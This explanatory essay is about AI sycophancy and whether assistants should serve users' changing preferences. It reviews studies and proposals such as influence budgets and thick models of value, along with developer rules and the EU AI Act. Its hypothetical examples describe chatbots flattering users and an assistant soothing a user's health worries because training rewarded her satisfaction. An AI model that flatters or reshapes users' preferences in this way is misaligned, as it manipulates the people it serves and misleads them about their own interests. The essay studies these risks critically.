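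A chatbot can also comfort someone without endorsing their view. Cheng and colleagues told both of their live chatbots to be polite, respectful and empathetic, and a warmer tone did not affect people's judgement of who was right in the imagined disputes. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made conversations with an agreeing chatbot enjoyable, whereas one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme. These findings suggest that a chatbot could acknowledge Leo's anger and still mention his brother's job, though he might like it less than one that simply agreed.

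More criticism is not always better. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help. If the chatbot told Leo that he had behaved badly and must apologise, he might do so without thinking about what he owed his brother. Asking him how his brother would describe the quarrel would leave more of the judgement to him.

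### Beyond a single conversation

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after one reply or one conversation, and Rathje and colleagues also used brief conversations. Leo might end the chat feeling entirely in the right, then apologise the next morning when he sees his brother. The effects of political persuasion by chatbots had mostly faded after several months, and the effects of a chatbot's agreement may fade too.

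Repeated use could make the effects of sycophancy last longer. People who choose chatbots that agree with them will keep hearing their own views, while participants in most persuasion experiments heard the opposing case once. The chatbot may also become better at agreeing. Researchers at Penn State found that language models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. One of the researchers, Calacci, says the benefits and risks of extended interactions with such models are not yet known.

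People may instead tire of sycophancy. Users liked the GPT-4o update in OpenAI's small trial, but Cheng and colleagues note that it drew a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic". Such obvious flattery may put people off, while a chatbot that agrees more subtly could keep their trust for longer.

Researchers could test this by giving people chatbots that differ only in how readily they agree, then following the users and a group with no chatbot for a year. They would need to record how satisfied the users were, whether people apologised, and what their friends and relatives thought of the outcome. They would also need to ask people at the start which of their views they would want someone to challenge, because those whose chatbots always agreed with them might no longer see any reason to want a challenge by the end of the year.

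## Which preferences should an AI system serve when it can change them?

Suppose that Alice, the user with health problems in Carroll and colleagues' example, asks her AI assistant in March to help her stay healthy. She also asks it to refuse any later request for fast food, because she knows she tends to give in after a long day. In June she tells it to drop the rule and order a burger, which is the kind of request she had told it to refuse.

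Alice could have sent that message for different reasons. Her doctor may have told her that her test results are good and a weekly burger will do no harm. She may be tired and hungry, as she foresaw. Or the assistant may have spent three months soothing her worries because training rewarded it for keeping her satisfied, as in the original example. Carroll and colleagues found a case against each of the eight training objectives they compared. Other researchers have proposed that a system should also consider how a preference changed, how much it changed or what it was for.

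### Telling a change of mind from a lapse

People often change their minds, even on serious questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and how much they drank. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

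When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs, and people who weighed more features were less consistent. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the link was weak (correlation of −0.12).

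Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were tired and saving effort, an AI system should follow their earlier choices. If they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, perhaps because they were still making up their minds or were not paying much attention. The choices fit either explanation in each case, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system needs people's reasons as well as their choices.

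The order of someone's answers can help a little in distinguishing lasting change from random variation. Suppose Ben sees one comparison ten times and answers AAAAAAABBB, while Carla answers ABAABAAABA. Both choose A seven times, so both score 0.7 on the study's measure of stability. But if Ben's answers were in random order, the chance of all three Bs coming last would be only 1 in 120. He has probably changed in some lasting way, although growing fatigue could produce the same pattern.

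Instability also makes people harder to predict. In one test, a model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so the study is better evidence about unsteady judgement than about how values develop over a life.

Alice's assistant has seen only one reversal, so it could wait to see whether she asks again. If a passing mood led her to ask on one evening in five, and the evenings were independent, the probability of her asking on three evenings in a row would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Waiting would therefore help the assistant rule out a mood, but it still couldn't tell whether its soothing had changed her, because steady influence also produces a steady preference.

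### Whether the change was her own

Nora Ammann has studied what makes a change of values legitimate, meaning that it came about in an acceptable way. In 2023, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposed that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes and should not prevent legitimate ones. A soothing assistant violates the first requirement, and an assistant that enforced Alice's March rule forever, whatever she learned, could violate the second.

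Ammann compares this with political legitimacy, which depends on how an institution reaches its decisions and not only on whether the decisions are good. She suggests testing for self-determination, or how far the person directs the change herself. Alice directs the change if she asks her doctor about burgers and thinks over the answer, but not if the assistant hides the risks from her until she stops worrying.

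To apply this test, an assistant needs a record of how her preferences changed, including what it told her. Her present preferences and her own account of the change are not enough, because she may not have noticed the soothing.

The test gives no clear answer for the tired evening, because Alice exercises self-determination both when she binds herself in March and when she tries to get free in June. Parfit's Russian socialist left his wife with the same difficulty. People's surroundings also shape their values. Someone whose employer has taught her to measure herself by her career may sincerely choose each step towards overwork. An assistant that helps her at every step respects her choices, but the employer shaped the preferences behind them.

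### A budget for influence

Developers could instead limit the amount of change without first deciding which changes are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should improve people's well-being only by policies that stay within an influence budget. The budget compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with her expected preferences under a baseline policy. If θₜ stands for her preferences at step t, and d is a measure of distance, the gap at that step is

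Δ(t) = d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ under the baseline)

and the system must satisfy two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is the total budget, and δ is meant to limit the speed of change. The limits require an estimate of what Alice would have come to want under the baseline, which nobody can observe.

The choice of baseline can reverse our judgment of an assistant. Suppose Alice's taste for fast food starts at 2 out of 10. Without an assistant, advertising and evening tiredness would raise it by a point a month. A good dietitian would keep it at 2. The table shows two possible assistants over three months.

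| Assistant | Her taste each month | Total gap from having no assistant | Total gap from having a dietitian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages her to keep the rule | 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Soothes her worries | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

With a budget of 4, the no-assistant baseline forbids the assistant that helps Alice and permits the one that soothes her, while the dietitian baseline does the opposite. *Constructive Alignment* recognises that the right baseline depends on the setting and may, in education for example, be a human tutor. It also accepts that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. But treating the dietitian baseline as the right one assumes that Alice ought to keep her taste for healthy food, which is part of what the budget was supposed to leave open.

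The limit δ also doesn't quite do what it is meant to do, because it restricts how far Alice's preferences are from the baseline at each step, not how fast they change. If δ is 2 and the baseline is the dietitian, the soothing assistant breaks the limit in the third month, when the gap reaches 3, even though her taste never rose by more than a point a month. An assistant that raised her taste by 2 points in the first month and then stopped would stay within the limit. To limit speed, developers would have to restrict how much the gap changes from one step to the next. The measure also compares expected preferences, so it could miss a policy that was equally likely to push someone far in either of two opposite directions.

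Under the proposal's four further constraints, a system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, leave her able to endorse the outcome afterwards, avoid worsening factual errors that affect her preferences, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The constraint on factual errors helps Alice most, because it forbids false reassurance about her health under any baseline. The endorsement requirement protects her less, since she would endorse the result if the assistant succeeded in soothing her. An assistant could also reduce her inner conflict by getting her to stop caring about her health. *Constructive Alignment* leaves all the numerical limits open and describes itself as a starting point.

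### What a good assistant would do

Preferences may be the wrong target for an AI system. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a system could aim for better-informed preferences when someone is only learning facts or thinking more clearly. But this does not work when the person's values themselves change, because the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. They propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help decide those norms.

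They argue that developers partly do this already. The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves, much as an examiner marks an essay by set criteria.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four traits for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change in acceptable ways. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

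This approach requires less knowledge of Alice's future preferences than a budget does. The assistant must know what people may fairly expect of it, and enough about her values to notice when a request conflicts with them. It could remind her that she asked for the rule herself, mention what worried her in March, and ask whether anything has changed.

If she answers that nothing has changed and she wants the burger, two of the traits conflict, because respecting her values favours refusing the order while respecting her choice favours placing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that an assistant should let values change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection and even drift, so the assistant still needs some test of which changes are legitimate.

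Roles can also have bad norms. People expect a restaurant's ordering assistant to sell food, so it would do its job well by talking Alice into a larger meal. The norms would be better if everyone affected helped to set them, but those people may share a prejudice. A society that expects wives to defer to their husbands might well agree that a good household assistant should encourage wives to defer.

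### What the rule was for

An assistant that knew why Alice made her rule could better judge when it applies. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons for them. Someone who puts her career before her friends has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what a value is about, how it supports other values and what would count as improving it.

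One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, represents a value as the things a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. In their study, a language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first said it should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. After reflection, they said they would look for things such as a chance for her to talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged which values would be wiser to follow in a given situation. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair.

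Suppose Alice made the rule because she wants the energy to play with her children. If she withdraws it because her children now eat burgers with their grandfather on Fridays and she misses being there, she may be serving the same value better. If she just wants a burger, the assistant has a reason to treat this as a passing want. To tell the difference, it needs to know why she made the rule, which it can ask her in March. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example in which someone asks for help with "healthy living" and the assistant finds out whether they want vitality and enjoyment or just better test results.

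This method goes wrong when the designers' theory of value excludes something a person values. Alice may think that eating what she likes without justifying it is part of a good life. An assistant that expects values to look more serious could mistake this for a craving. Likewise, in the abortion interviews, a believer may care about obeying scripture, not only about mentors and conscience. If the interview leads her to replace obedience to scripture with mentors and conscience, it may have either uncovered or changed what she values.

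Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical and leave open how anyone could reliably tell whether an assistant is helping users think through their values or subtly manipulating them.

### Keeping up with a changing society

An assistant can also hold people back by serving the values they used to have. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would fit current social conditions best. At each step, the assistant updates its picture by

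M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

where λ is its speed of learning. The person moves towards E with strength w as she learns from society, and the assistant pulls her towards M with strength α. Because M is built from her past, the assistant pulls her backwards when society moves. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends.

We can see how large this effect is by leaving out those two additions and letting E move a distance v at every step. Once the person and the assistant are both moving at the same speed as society, the assistant is v ÷ λ behind her, and she is behind society by

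v × (1 + α ÷ λ) ÷ w

If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, she lags by 0.1 without the assistant. With the assistant, when α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, she lags by 0.4. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.6, the lag falls to 0.15. This agrees with Tomašev and colleagues, who conclude that fixed alignment risks locking values in and that more adaptive alignment may be better.

An adaptive assistant needs only an up-to-date estimate of what Alice values. But an assistant that learns quickly will conclude from a few weeks of eating burgers that her values have changed, whether those weeks followed a visit to the doctor or three months of soothing. The model also allows for what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when its estimate matches their own values, so they may keep trusting one that shares their mistakes.

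Fitting in with society is also a poor standard for someone who is right to resist it. In a slave-owning society, E might include accepting slavery, so an abolitionist would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that E is morally right, and they note that resistance can be morally necessary. Their model shows how an assistant could slow people's adaptation to society, but not when slowing it would be bad.

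### Alice's message under each proposal

None of these works discusses what to do when Alice withdraws her rule. The table's entries are inferences about what each proposal would recommend for each of the three possible reasons behind her message.

| Proposal | The doctor gave her good news | She is tired | The assistant soothed her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Lift the rule | Unclear, since she chose freely both times | Correct the reassurance before lifting the rule |
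| Influence budget | Lift the rule, since the assistant did not cause the change | No objection to lifting it | Depends on the baseline |
| Norms of a good assistant | Lift the rule | Remind her why she made it, with no clear answer if she insists | Correct the reassurance, then let her decide |
| Thick models of value | Lift the rule if a weekly burger fits its purpose | Treat the burger as a passing want and keep the rule | Ask again what she cares about, though the soothing may have shaped her answer |
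| Adaptive alignment | Lift the rule | Lift it if she keeps asking | Lift it if she keeps asking |

The doctor's news causes little disagreement because Alice would have wanted the same thing in March if she had known. The tired evening is harder, but the assistant could prevent much of the difficulty by asking her in March what it should do if she changes her mind. She might choose a day's delay, a word with her sister, or no change before her next check-up. Her answer, a meta-preference, would give the assistant a rule for June that she chose herself. It would not settle everything, because June Alice may reject those conditions too. Whether the assistant should still refuse then depends on the stakes. If it refuses to place an order, she can still buy a burger herself, so it can keep her rule without taking control of her life. An assistant that controlled her bank account would need a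 much better reason to refuse.

Waiting or talking with Alice doesn't address the assistant's soothing, because by then she sincerely wants the rule gone. The assistant would have to recognise its own influence, which training rewarded. Someone else therefore needs to check what it has been telling her, either the assistant's developer or an outside auditor with access to the conversations.

### What developers and the law require

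Developers' rules and European law already restrict manipulation. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ban steering users to pursue the model's own agenda. The ban covers psychological manipulation and leaving out relevant facts or stressing them selectively. The rules also prohibit sycophancy.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation. Under the constitution, Claude should also protect users' ability to reason for themselves, and their reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection.

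Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

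An assistant that lied to Alice about her health would probably violate these rules, but they are much less clear about gradual, unintended influence. Suppose the assistant tells her no lies but turns "stay healthy" into a daily calorie target, because a number is easy to track, and congratulates her whenever she meets it. A year later, she cares more about the number than about how she feels. Edelman and colleagues use the term "value collapse" for this drift from rich values to thin, measurable goals. The assistant had no agenda and would willingly have disclosed everything it did, so it might violate neither OpenAI's ban on steering nor Anthropic's disclosure test. Anthropic's standard of endorsement on reflection fits the case better, but somebody would have to notice the change before asking Alice to reflect on it.

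The law has a similar gap. The ban can apply to a system that distorts behaviour without aiming to, but the system must still have used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and praise for meeting a target may not count as one. The ban also concerns impaired decisions, whereas Alice may decide carefully and with full information, but by values that have shifted. A court would also need some idea of what she would have wanted without the assistant to show that she would have decided differently, which is the baseline problem again.

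Alice herself may not be able to report the change. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* argues that conversations with AI can alter people's values without their noticing and alienate them from their own identity. Because language models tend to express Western values, they may shift many users' values in the same direction. The article responds to Aboodi, who disputes that such shifts deserve this concern. In the experiments on conversation and values, the shift towards personal values had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, so there is still little evidence of lasting change of this kind.

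Edelman and colleagues see a more general weakness in written principles, with the Model Spec and Anthropic's method of training on a constitution among their examples. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful" might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't specify which. The criticism is fair, but an influence budget is no more definite until someone chooses B, δ and the baseline. Written principles at least let users see what a developer has promised.

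Even perfectly clear rules about single replies could not catch Alice's calorie target, because no single reply caused the harm. As with sycophancy, developers would have to compare users whose assistants behaved differently over many months. *Constructive Alignment* calls for tests of such long-term effects, with stricter requirements for systems that are persistent, personalised or highly influential. Such a comparison could show that Alice's assistant had moved her towards caring about calories. To decide whether it should have, the developers would still need a view about which changes are acceptable. Alice could give them hers at the start, before the assistant could influence it.
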